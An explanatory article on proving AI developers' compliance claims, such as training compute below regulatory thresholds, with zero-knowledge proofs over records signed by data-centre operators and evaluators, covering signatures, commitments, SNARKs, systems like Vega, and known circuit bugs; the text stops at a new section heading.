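# Zero-knowledge proofs of signed third-party statements for verifying AI developers' claims

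## The problem and the tools: signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The holder of a signed document can use such a proof to show that a named third party signed it and that its contents meet some condition, while keeping the document private. In AI governance, the holder would be a company that trains AI models, and the document would be a record about one of those models. Somebody outside the company, such as the operator of the data centre where the training ran, would sign the record. An auditor could then learn, on the operator's word, that training took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, without seeing the record.

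The method addresses what Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, call a "verification dilemma", in which someone who wants to prove a fact must often either reveal far more than the fact or leave it unproven. Their opening case is TargetSmart, an American campaign-data firm that gave a would-be investor its source code and client information during deal talks. TargetSmart later alleged in court that the investor represented its chief competitor and had leaked the material to that competitor. A nondisclosure agreement covered the talks, but such an agreement offers only a chance of damages after a leak.

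AI developers face much the same problem. Outsiders want to know how much computing power was used to train a model, what data it was trained on and how it performed on tests for dangerous capabilities. The evidence is in cluster logs, data inventories and test transcripts, which are also the records a competitor would most like to see.

### Compute thresholds and self-reporting

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". That puts it in the class of models with systemic risk, whose developers have heavier legal duties.

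The American figure is ten times higher. It comes from Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which imposed federal reporting requirements on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but state legislators kept the number, as the law firm McDermott points out in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted laws on the most advanced models by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

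California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's original bill added a $100 million cost test and covered models distilled from larger ones. The amended version dropped both provisions and followed California (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), but the requirement starts in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A bipartisan House draft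 would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

None of these regimes routinely has an outsider count the computation. Article 52, in the European Commission's text, requires the company that made the model to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and to supply the evidence itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let the company choose any estimation method, as long as the result is accurate to within 30% in the company's "best judgement". A company that estimates its run at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be within that margin and still have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

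The guidelines offer two formulas. The hardware-based one is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second and U the average share of that peak that the run achieved. The other starts from the model. For large dense language models C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. Nearly every quantity here is a trade secret at some company or other. They also give each other away: a rival who learns C exactly and has a good idea of P can divide and get D.

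A company must notify the Commission only if its model is above the compute threshold. A company that is below the threshold, or has convinced itself that it is, files nothing, so the Commission has no estimate to check. The Commission can still designate a model that no company has reported. Since 2 August 2026 it can also demand information and access to a model, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For now, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the Commission's preferred first step. Access to a model would not settle a dispute over compute, because tests on a finished model give at best a rough estimate of how many operations went into it.

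California requires even less on this point. With each new frontier model, a developer must publish a report covering things such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not the compute figure. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their own risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets if they describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years. Legislators noticed the gap and required the California Department of Technology to advise, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider, including whether coverage is "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

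Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that both the EU threshold and the former federal one rely on self-reporting, and that no technical means of checking a training run exists. They propose a proof of training, which would show that the computation took place as claimed. A signature from someone who was in a position to watch the run is a cheaper but much more modest remedy.

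### A developer, an operator and an evaluator

Suppose a developer rents 12,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a data-centre operator for 90 days, or 25.9 million chip-hours, and trains one model on them. The Commission's guidelines list the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the cluster could have performed at most 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This peak is for 16-bit arithmetic. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the maximum holds only if the run stayed at 16 bits. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the run used 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. For comparison, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

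The operator meters its customers' usage for billing. At the end of the run, it writes down the customer, chip type, dates and chip-hours in a fixed format and signs the record. An outside evaluator tests the finished model for its ability to help with biological weapons. The model scores 11 out of 100, and the evaluator signs that result. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 20.

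The operator and the evaluator are the issuers, the third parties whose signatures make the statements credible. The developer holds both signed statements. The verifier in this example is a Californian regulator who wants to know whether the compute was below 10^26 and whether the score was below 20. Each of these yes-or-no conditions is called a predicate. The developer is willing to answer yes to both but doesn't want to reveal the size of its cluster, the length of the run or the exact score.

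### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 outputs 256 bits whether the input is a word or a file holding a trillion model weights. Changing a single letter produces a very different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to construct an input that produces a given hash, so a hash can be used to identify a file. In the example, the evaluator writes the hash of the model's weights (the model digest) into the test record, which ties the result to exactly one version of the model.

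A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The issuer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a public key that anybody can use to check the signature. RSA, one of the oldest schemes, can be worked by hand with unrealistically small numbers. Suppose the operator publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a record whose hash is 4, the operator computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The regulator checks it by computing 16^3 = 4,096 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash of the record.

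The secret 7 undoes the public 3 because 33 is 3 × 11, and anyone who can factor 33 can work out the 7. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the usual standard of security, called unforgeability. It requires that an attacker with valid signatures on any number of messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one in any feasible amount of computing time.

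If the developer alters one digit of the chip-hours, the hash of the record changes and the operator's signature no longer matches. This makes a signed record better evidence than a PDF with a logo on it. But the regulator needs the record itself to compute the hash and check the signature, so with an ordinary signature the developer must still either disclose the record or leave its claim unverified.

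### Commitments and Merkle roots

A commitment lets the developer fix a value now and reveal it later, like a sealed envelope. Balan and colleagues say it must reveal nothing about the value before it is opened (hiding), and the developer must not be able to open it to a different value (binding).

A hash alone is binding but may not hide the value. If the developer published the hash of its test score, the regulator could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. To prevent such guessing, the developer mixes in a long random number r and publishes the hash of r and its score, 11, together. To open the commitment, the developer reveals r and the score. It cannot find another random number that would make a score of 9 fit the same hash. Companies can commit to model weights in the same way. Balan and colleagues suggest this as a defence against a provider that sells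 access to one model and secretly serves a cheaper one, since customers could check each output against the commitment.

Commitments often cover a long list. If the operator writes one record per chip per day, for example, it will have 1.08 million records after 90 days. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the operator commit to the whole list with a single hash. With four records, the operator first hashes each record to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. Finally, it hashes h12 and h34 together to get the Merkle root.

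To show that record 3 is on the list, the developer gives the regulator record 3, h4 and h12. The regulator hashes record 3, combines the result with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the root. Records 1, 2 and 4 stay hidden, provided each contains its own randomness so that nobody can guess it from its hash. Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof. For 1.08 million records the proof takes 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, and the operator needs to sign only the root. In the scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes one hash before training begins, which covers the model's architecture and the Merkle roots of its dataset and of its starting weights. The developer can later open a single batch of data without exposing the rest.

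### Zero-knowledge proofs

With these tools, the developer can commit to a record and later reveal all or part of it. To prove that the record has some property without revealing it, the developer needs a zero-knowledge proof.

In a standard illustration, someone owns two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, and has a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and brings them out again. The owner then says whether the friend swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, the owner gets it right every time. If they are the same, the owner can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

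The game has the three properties that cryptographers ask for. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim succeeds. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim fails, except with a probability that more rounds can make arbitrarily small. Zero knowledge means that the friend learns only that the balls differ, and not which one is red. The formal argument is that the friend already knew, each time, whether they had swapped the balls. They could have written out the full record of correct answers without the owner, so the record cannot contain anything new to them.

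In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, given secure commitments, such a proof exists for every claim that a computer can check quickly once it has the right secret input. That input is called the witness. In the example the witness is the operator's record S together with the signature σ on it, the public information is the operator's public key, and the developer's claim reads:

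I know a record S and a signature σ such that σ is the operator's valid signature on S, and the compute stated in S is below 10^26.

The developer has to prove that it knows a signature, which cryptographers call a proof of knowledge. A proof that a signature exists would be worthless, because under the toy key above, every possible hash from 0 to 32 has a number that would pass as its signature, including the hashes of records that the operator never saw. Balan and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with hashes. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as SHA-256 outputs, so two inputs with the same hash must exist, but finding such a pair would be an achievement.

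The game with the balls requires both people to take part, but a regulator would rather receive a file. In a non-interactive proof, the prover produces that file alone. It usually replaces the verifier's random choices with values taken from a hash of its own earlier messages, whose output it cannot control. Any number of verifiers can then check the same file.

A "succinct" proof is short and quick to check, even when the claim behind it took a great deal of computation. In the most compact systems, a proof is around 200 bytes long regardless of the size of the computation. A proof of this kind is called a SNARK, for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against cheats with limited computing power. Some SNARKs also depend on a one-time setup by a trusted party. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs, so a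 regulator would want to know who ran it.

The computational work falls on the prover. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the fastest system for language models needs about 15 minutes to prove a single pass of data through a model of 13 billion parameters. Checking one signature and comparing one number with 10^26 takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

### Signed and true

The simplest use Bamberger and colleagues give for zero-knowledge proofs is letting people prove they are of age without revealing their name or birthday. This only works if the birthday comes from someone other than the person proving their age, because anyone could type in a date more than eighteen years ago and prove that the date is that old. Even when an authority supplies the birthday, the proof relies on what the authority stated, which may be wrong.

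The regulator in the example is in the same position. It receives a valid proof and now knows that someone with the operator's private key signed a record with a compute figure below 10^26, but it doesn't know whether the model really took that little compute. The operator's meter may have missed a row of racks, or the operator may have copied the figure from a form that the developer filled in. The developer may have trained for two more months in another company's data centre, which this operator knows nothing about. A thief may have had the key. In each case the signature and the proof are valid. Soundness also holds, because the developer proved only that it has such a signed record, which is true.

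Both technical papers run into this problem. Balan and colleagues discuss C2PA, an industry standard under which cameras and editing programs sign photographs to show where they came from. Someone who compromises the editing program can put a valid signature on any picture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that when every commitment comes from the company doing the training, the company can invent a consistent set of them for "phantom computations" that never ran. They propose having an auditor's own device monitor the network cables between the machines. Hashes and signatures can tie records to one another, but a person or device must first observe what happens in the data centre.

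Zero-knowledge proofs remove an ordinary safeguard: the chance that someone reading a record will notice an error nobody thought to check for. A regulator who reads the operator's record might notice that it bills the developer for 90 days on an account opened 30 days ago, but one who gets only the proof will miss this unless someone wrote that check into the predicate beforehand.

Still, requiring the operator's signature improves on the present system of self-reporting, in which a company can publish a false compute figure on its own. With the requirement, a false figure can be signed only if the operator lies, makes a mistake or loses control of its key. An investigator can later check what the operator signed against its invoices and electricity bills.

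## How a developer proves it holds a validly signed statement without showing it

The developer in the example holds the operator's signed usage record and wants to answer one question about it. Let m be the record, s the signature, pk the operator's public key and P the regulator's condition, with P(m) = 1 if the record meets it. The developer's claim from the previous section then reads:

I know m and s such that Verify(pk, m, s) = 1 and P(m) = 1.

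Verify is the ordinary signature check. The regulator knows the public key pk and the predicate P, while the developer keeps the witness, which is the message m and the signature s, to itself. *On the (In)security of SNARKs in the Presence of Oracles* (Fiore and Nitulescu, 2016) uses the same claim as its test case. Alice has collected signatures from Bob and must show a third party that she has one on a message m with P(m) = 1.

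Both halves of the proof must concern the same record m. Otherwise the developer could combine a real signature on one record with an invented record that meets the condition. The regulator must also get the public key pk from somebody other than the developer, because otherwise the developer could generate its own key pair and sign its own record.

### From signed record to proof

The operator first writes the record as a fixed sequence of bytes and signs it, as it might for any customer. Only the developer and the regulator take part in the remaining steps.

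They need the two checks in the form of a circuit, a list of equations that use only addition and multiplication. The toy RSA key from the previous section, with public numbers 33 and 3, shows what this looks like. The operator's signature on a record with hash 4 was 16, because 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. A circuit has no operation for taking remainders, so the developer supplies the quotient q as an extra hidden number, and the equations confirm it:

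a = s × s
b = a × s
b = 33 × q + h

With s = 16, the developer fills in a = 256, b = 4,096, q = 124 and h = 4, and all three equations hold. A real circuit has many more equations, including those that compute the hash h from the record m.

The circuit also expresses the regulator's condition as equations. At its 16-bit peak speed, an H100 would need about 28.1 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, so the regulator can ask whether the record shows at most 28,086,731. The record shows 25,920,000, so the developer supplies the difference, 2,166,731, as 25 binary digits. For each digit d, the circuit has the equation d × (d − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, and one more equation requires the binary number they form to equal the difference. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so if the record showed 30 million chip-hours, the negative difference would wrap around to a positive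 number too large to fit into 25 binary digits.

The developer must now prove that it can satisfy all the equations without revealing the numbers. *ADSNARK* (Backes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2014) builds on proof systems in which the software encodes the whole list as one polynomial that is zero at point 1 if the first equation holds, at point 2 if the second holds, and so on. If all of them hold, the polynomial is divisible by (X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3)… and the developer can compute the quotient. The verifier checks the division at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, and the prime typically has about 77 digits, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. Because one point is enough, a proof about a million equations can be very short. To hide the numbers, the developer also adds random multiples of the divisor, which do not affect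 the check.

Finally, the regulator runs a checking program on pk, P and the proof, and gets a yes or a no. To stop anyone from reusing an old proof, it can first send the developer a fresh random number to include in the proof. With digital driving licences, the phone also signs the random number with a key that never leaves its secure chip. The licence contains the matching public key, so a thief with only a copy of the licence cannot make proofs from it. An operator could include the developer's public key in the record for the same purpose.

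### Signatures designed for such proofs

Early researchers considered circuits far too slow, so they designed signatures that need none. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *A Signature Scheme with Efficient Protocols*, published a well-known one in 2002. The issuer's public key consists of four numbers n, a, b and c, and its private key is a prime factor of n. To sign a message m, the issuer picks a random prime e and a random number r and computes a v for which

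v^e = a^m × b^r × c (modulo n).

The signature is the triple (e, r, v). Only someone who can factor n knows how to find such a v for a given m. The message is in an exponent, and proving that one knows an exponent takes very little computation.

In a small example, the developer wants to prove that it knows which power of 2 equals 13 modulo 23. The answer is 7, since 2^7 = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. The developer picks a random exponent, say 5, and sends 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. The regulator replies with a random challenge, say 3. The developer answers with 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11 (exponents count modulo 11 because powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after 11 steps). The regulator checks that 2^4 and 9 × 13^3 are both 16 modulo 23, and accepts. It learns nothing about the 7, because the random 5 masks it.

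Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also give a version that signs a block of messages, each in its own exponent, so a holder can prove something about the chip-hours while keeping the dates hidden. In another of their protocols, the issuer signs a value it cannot see. This is useful for anonymity but unsuitable here, because the operator's signature is evidence only if the operator knows what it is signing.

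BBS, a later signature scheme, covers many fields with one signature of constant size. The holder can reveal some fields and prove that it has a signature on the rest. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, has been drafting a specification for BBS, and revision 10 was set to expire in July 2026. With BBS alone, the holder can only show or hide a field. Proving that a hidden number is below a limit requires an additional proof. *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a standard for such additional proofs.

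The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, adopted a relative of these schemes, called direct anonymous attestation, for its security chips, known as trusted platform modules. A chip proves that it holds a certificate from its issuer without revealing which chip it is. If somebody extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, verifiers can recognise and refuse proofs made with that secret. A developer whose records come from thousands of chips could use this scheme to hide the make-up of its cluster.

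These schemes are fast, but each new feature needs new work by specialised cryptographers, as *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (Babel and Sedlmeir, 2023) points out. For example, identity projects wanted credentials that one issuer could delegate to another without revealing the chain between them. Cryptographers took some years to find solutions, and the pilot projects still had not built them in. The issuer must also adopt the special signature scheme, and a data-centre operator has little reason to do so to satisfy a customer's regulator.

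General-purpose proofs work with signatures that issuers already produce. The regulator can ask a new question by changing the circuit, and the operator doesn't need to know. Since thresholds and definitions in AI law keep changing, this flexibility is worth a lot of computing time.

### Why ordinary signatures are costly in a circuit

Most issuers sign with RSA or with ECDSA, a more compact scheme that uses elliptic curves. Both start by hashing the message. Hash functions shuffle and combine bits, which a processor does very quickly, but a circuit represents each bit as a separate number with its own equations. Backes and colleagues cite about 24,000 multiplications for hashing a single short input with SHA-1, an older and simpler function than SHA-256.

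The circuit must then check the signature itself. ECDSA works with points on a curve whose coordinates are numbers modulo a particular 256-bit prime, while the proof system has its own prime modulus. If the two primes differ, the circuit has to split each coordinate into pieces, multiply the pieces separately and check every carry and remainder. This emulation makes each operation take up to a thousand times as much computation, according to *Vega* (Kaviani and Setty, 2025). RSA has a similar problem with even longer numbers. The Ethereum Foundation, which publishes design patterns for such proofs, estimates that checking one signature takes millions of equations for RSA with 4,096-bit keys or ECDSA on a larger curve.

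Kaviani and Setty avoid emulation by running the proof system on T-256, a curve other researchers constructed so that its prime matches that of P-256, the most common ECDSA curve. ECDSA also uses a second, slightly smaller prime, and earlier systems still emulated arithmetic modulo this prime. Kaviani and Setty rearrange the signature equation so that numbers modulo this prime fit into the circuit unchanged. Checking an ECDSA signature on an already hashed message then takes about 10,000 equations.

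### Vega

Vega, a system from Berkeley and Microsoft (Kaviani and Setty, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), proves facts about digital driving licences and similar documents without a trusted setup. For a 1,920-byte licence, proving that the holder is over a certain age takes 92 milliseconds, and checking the 108 kB proof takes 23 milliseconds.

Microsoft's *Vega* describes the 92 milliseconds as the speed on a "commodity client device". In fact, Kaviani and Setty measured it on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors, after 65 milliseconds of preparation. With one thread, proving takes 237 milliseconds. They ran two other recent systems on the same machine:

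| System | Preparation per document | Proving | Checking | Proof size | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vega, 16 threads | 65 ms | 92 ms | 23 ms | 108 kB | No |
| Vega, 1 thread | 390 ms | 237 ms | 57 ms | 108 kB | No |
| Longfellow (Google), 1 thread | None | 501 ms | 244 ms | 325 kB | No |
| Crescent (Microsoft), 16 threads | 26 s | 182 ms | 89 ms | 16 kB | Yes |

Much of Vega's speed comes from reusing work. SHA-256 processes a message in blocks of 64 bytes and applies the same operation to each, so a 1,920-byte document requires about 30 identical steps. Kaviani and Setty write the equations for one step, where a simple circuit would contain them for all 30, and "fold" the sets of numbers from the 30 steps into one. Roughly, the prover multiplies each set by a random weight and adds them up, with a correction term for the multiplications. If any step was wrong, the combined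 set will almost certainly violate the equations, so the prover needs a full proof only for that one set.

It also saves work across proofs. The document and the issuer's signature never change, so the prover commits to them once. For each new verifier, the prover refreshes the commitments with new randomness, which takes less computation than making new ones and prevents verifiers from recognising that two proofs concern the same document. A developer could prepare the operator's record once, then use it to answer questions from regulators in Brussels and Sacramento.

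Vega's other main technique avoids parsing the whole document. To find the birth date in a licence, software normally reads the document from the start and interprets each field, and a circuit that does this is large and easy to get wrong. In Vega, the prover states where the field is, for example "the device key starts at byte 847", and supplies the bytes. The circuit looks them up in the signed document, checks that they begin with the right field label, and checks that they are adjacent so that the prover cannot assemble a value from different places. Another lookup hides the document's length. The circuit always hashes up to a fixed maximum length, keeps the intermediate hash after every block, and lets the prover secretly select the hash at the point where the real document ends. If the prover selects a different one, the issuer's signature doesn't match.

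A developer that files a few proofs a year could wait an hour for each, so generating a proof in milliseconds matters less than it does for people proving their age online. The more useful results are that the operator can keep signing as it always has and that a regulator can change its question without a new setup ceremony.

### Why a false claim should fail

A developer cannot get the regulator to accept a proof unless the operator signed a record that meets the condition. Cryptographers establish this by showing that a developer who could get a proof accepted without such a signed record could also forge the operator's signature.

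A proof system has the proof-of-knowledge property if, for any program that produces acceptable proofs, an efficient procedure called an extractor can recover the witness from the program and its inputs. The example with powers of 2 shows how this can work. The extractor runs the developer's program until it has sent the 9, saves its state, and continues from there twice with different challenges. Challenge 3 gives the answer 4. Challenge 4 gives 5 + 4 × 7 = 33, which is 0 modulo 11. The challenges differ by 1 and the answers by −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the secret exponent. The secret can therefore be recovered from any program that can answer both challenges. The extractor appears only in the mathematical argument, since a regulator cannot rewind a real developer's program. For SNARKs, the system's security usually rests on the assumption that such an extractor exists.

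Applying the extractor to the cheating developer produces an m and an s with Verify(pk, m, s) = 1 and P(m) = 1. The operator never signed such an m, so s is a forgery. The developer's chance of cheating successfully is therefore at most the chance that the extractor fails plus the chance of forging a signature, and both are negligible. Backes and colleagues use this argument for the general method of putting a signature check into a SNARK.

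The argument has a gap when the prover can also request signatures. The usual definition of an extractor covers only programs that receive all their inputs at the start, so it excludes a prover that requests signatures from someone else as it runs. A developer can do something close to requesting signatures, because it decides which jobs to run and so influences what the operator records and signs.

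Combining the developer and the signer into a single program that contains the signing key doesn't solve the problem. This program makes no outside requests, so it has an extractor. But the extractor needs the same inputs as the program, including the signing key, and signing with a key one already has isn't forgery.

Fiore and Nitulescu therefore define a stronger kind of SNARK, the O-SNARK (O for "oracle", here a signer that answers requests). Its extractor must work given the prover's inputs and a list of the requests and replies. They prove that no SNARK meets this definition for every signature scheme, assuming one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute and hard to reverse). For any limit on proof length, there is an unforgeable signature scheme with which every SNARK within that limit fails to meet the definition.

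The result is only that bad signature schemes exist, and Fiore and Nitulescu suggest that such schemes may be degenerate. They also show that any SNARK is safe with schemes that hash the message before signing, as ECDSA and RSA normally do, provided the hash function behaves like a random one. SHA-256 isn't a random function, so treating it as one is a heuristic, but cryptographers rely on the same heuristic in many other places, including most non-interactive proofs. The practical lesson is to avoid exotic signature schemes that nobody has analysed together with the proof system.

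### Proofs about many signed values

If the operator knows the question in advance, it can add up the chip-hours and sign the total as a single record. Suppose instead that it signs each of the 1.08 million daily chip records separately with ECDSA, and a regulator later asks about the busiest week. Even at Vega's 10,000 equations per signature, the circuit would need more than 10 billion equations for the signatures alone.

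Backes and colleagues had electricity meters in mind. A meter signs about a thousand readings a month, and the customer proves that the bill is right without revealing when they were at home. ADSNARK moves the signatures out of the circuit. The meter gives each reading x a tag

μ = φ + κ × x

where κ is a secret number and φ is a pseudorandom number derived from a label, such as the time of the reading. These tags can be added. If κ = 5 and the two values of φ are 3 and 8, readings of 10 and 20 get the tags 53 and 108. The tags add up to 161, which is exactly the right tag for the sum of the readings, since (3 + 8) + 5 × 30 = 161. A customer can thus show that a total comes from genuine readings without a signature check for each one. Because every reading has its own label, the customer can't use the cheapest hour over and over, and a developer couldn't count its quietest day 90 times.

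Moving the signature checks out of the circuit cut the proving time for a thousand readings from 491 seconds to 20 seconds, but it increased the size of a proof that anyone can check from 0.3 kB to 126 kB.

*Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs on Signed Data with Applications to Verifiable Computation* (Fiore and Tucker, 2022) extends the idea to continuous streams of data. In its system, SPHINX, the prover commits to the list of values and uses a SNARK to show that the answer is correct for that list. The prover must then show that the list is the one the issuer signed. It receives random weights and computes the weighted sum of the committed values. The signatures can be combined like the tags above, so the prover uses them to show that the signed values have the same weighted sum. If the lists differ in even one place, the sums will almost certainly differ. Proving was 15 to 1,300 times as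 fast as with a comparable general-purpose system.

Checking a proof over a million values took nearly 20 seconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for an ordinary SNARK. In *Verification-efficient Homomorphic Signatures for Verifiable Computation over Data Streams*, Anthoine, Cozzo and Fiore made checking up to 88 times faster for values that are consecutive in the stream, such as a single week's records. A regulator could accept a 20-second check, but the greater difficulty is that both ADSNARK and SPHINX require the operator to produce special tags or signatures.

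### Bugs in circuits and programs

The security argument holds only if the circuit expresses the right checks and the software implements the proof system correctly. Most of the failures that became known in 2025 and 2026 were errors in the circuit or the software.

In the toy circuit, one missing limit is enough to let a developer prove it has a signature that was never made. Suppose the circuit's arithmetic is modulo 65,537. A correct circuit also has to limit q to at most 992, the largest quotient that a real signature can produce, but the programmer forgets this. To fake a signature on a record with hash 5, the developer sets s = 1, which makes b = 1, and looks for a q with 33 × q + 5 = 1. No whole number works in ordinary arithmetic, but 57,593 works modulo 65,537. All three equations hold and the proof is valid, although the operator signed nothing. Testing with real signatures would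 never reveal the bug, since they pass with or without the limit.

Real systems have had the same kind of bug. Many developers now use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly and saves them from writing circuits. Cantina's *The 2026 guide to securing ZKPs* describes a missing constraint in one zkVM, RISC Zero, that let a prover produce an accepted proof of a wrong division result. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct’s SP1 zkVM* reports that in another, SP1, if a program stopped early, nothing constrained the value representing its output. SP1 also did not enforce a flag confirming that a proof covered the whole run, and one of its software libraries checked some calculations incompletely. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reported that SP1's maker fixed these flaws before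 they became public.

Even when the proof system works, the program it proves was run may have bugs. In 2026 Google researchers announced that they had found an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography. They kept the circuit secret but published a zero-knowledge proof of how many operations it needed. The proof showed that a simulator written in Rust had run the circuit, confirmed that it computed the right function and counted its operations. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits looked for inputs that would make the simulator miscount. The firm found memory-safety and logic errors, and used them to forge a proof that it had a better circuit than Google's.

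This is a close precedent for a developer's proof to a regulator, because Google was also making a public claim about something it would not show. The forgers only had to find a mistake in the checking program, which anyone could read, and didn't have to break any cryptography. Before accepting any proofs, a regulator should therefore publish its checking program and pay people to attack it. It should also require developers to keep the hidden records so that an investigator can open them if somebody later finds a bug.

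Document formats can also cause problems. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025) lists 13 issues in Google's system for proofs about digital identity documents, two of them high-severity. Trail of Bits summarises one of these two as "mdoc attribute check can be bypassed". An mdoc is a digital document such as a driving licence, and the attribute check is the part of the system that corresponds to P. A less serious issue concerned how the software encoded field lengths.

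Vega's lookups avoid much of this code, but they rely on the issuer to format documents correctly and on each field label appearing only once. The holder of a driving licence can't write anything into it, but if an operator's record included a job name chosen by the developer, the developer could enter text that looks like the chip-hours label followed by a small number, and then point the circuit to that text. The signature would still be valid because the operator would have signed those bytes.

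The step that makes a proof non-interactive can also go wrong. The hash that replaces the regulator's random challenge must cover all of the prover's earlier messages. Suppose the software in the example with powers of 2 leaves the prover's first message out of the hash. The prover can then work out the challenge before choosing that message. If the challenge is 3, the prover can pick any answer, say 9, and calculate that a first message of 12 will fit, because 2^9 and 12 × 13³ both equal 6 modulo 23. It then passes the test without knowing the secret exponent. The Longfellow review found a related but much milder problem. Tags meant to keep different parts of the hashed messages apart could coincide, which the reviewers classed as informational.

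Audits find many such mistakes but cannot show that none are left. Formal verification can rule them out for the properties it covers. Engineers write the circuit or protocol in a language such as Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer, and then prove that it has the property they want. For the toy circuit, they would try to prove that any numbers satisfying the equations include a valid signature. Without the limit on q, this is false, so they could not prove it.

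*ArkLib* describes a growing set of Lean libraries for this work. ArkLib covers the main building blocks of modern SNARKs, including the conversion to non-interactive form, and its companion Clean is for writing and specifying circuits. Many provers that companies use are written in Rust, so other tools translate Rust code into Lean. The guarantee covers only what has been verified. A verified proof system would not have prevented the forgery of Google's result, because the mistakes were in the simulator. Someone also has to state correctly what the program should do, and for an AI regulator that includes translating a legal definition into P.

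### Trusted setup and quantum computers

In SNARKs with a trusted setup, the secret is the random point at which the verifier checks the polynomials. The people who run the setup publish the point in encrypted form and destroy the original, because a developer who knew it could construct a polynomial that passes at that point and nowhere else. Many participants usually generate the point together, and it stays secret as long as at least one of them is honest. In Groth16, the system behind Crescent's small proofs, every circuit needs its own setup, so a regulator would have to run a new one for each new question and after each bug fix. The regulator could run the setup alone if nobody else relied on the proofs, but a second regulator who relied on them would have to trust the first. Vega and Longfellow need no trusted setup, and their larger proofs are a minor drawback for a public authority.

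In the longer term, a large enough quantum computer could calculate an RSA or ECDSA private key from the public key, and the Ethereum Foundation notes that a proof is only as good as the signature it contains. Google estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could carry out the attack in minutes on the curve that Bitcoin uses. Anyone with such a machine could sign new records in the operator's name. Proofs that a regulator had received and dated before then would still be good evidence, but later proofs would not, even if they were made from old records. The hidden data can stay confidential for longer. ADSNARK's zero-knowledge property, for example, is statistical, so even someone with unlimited computing power could learn almost nothing about that data from a proof.

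## What the issuer must sign and what each answer reveals

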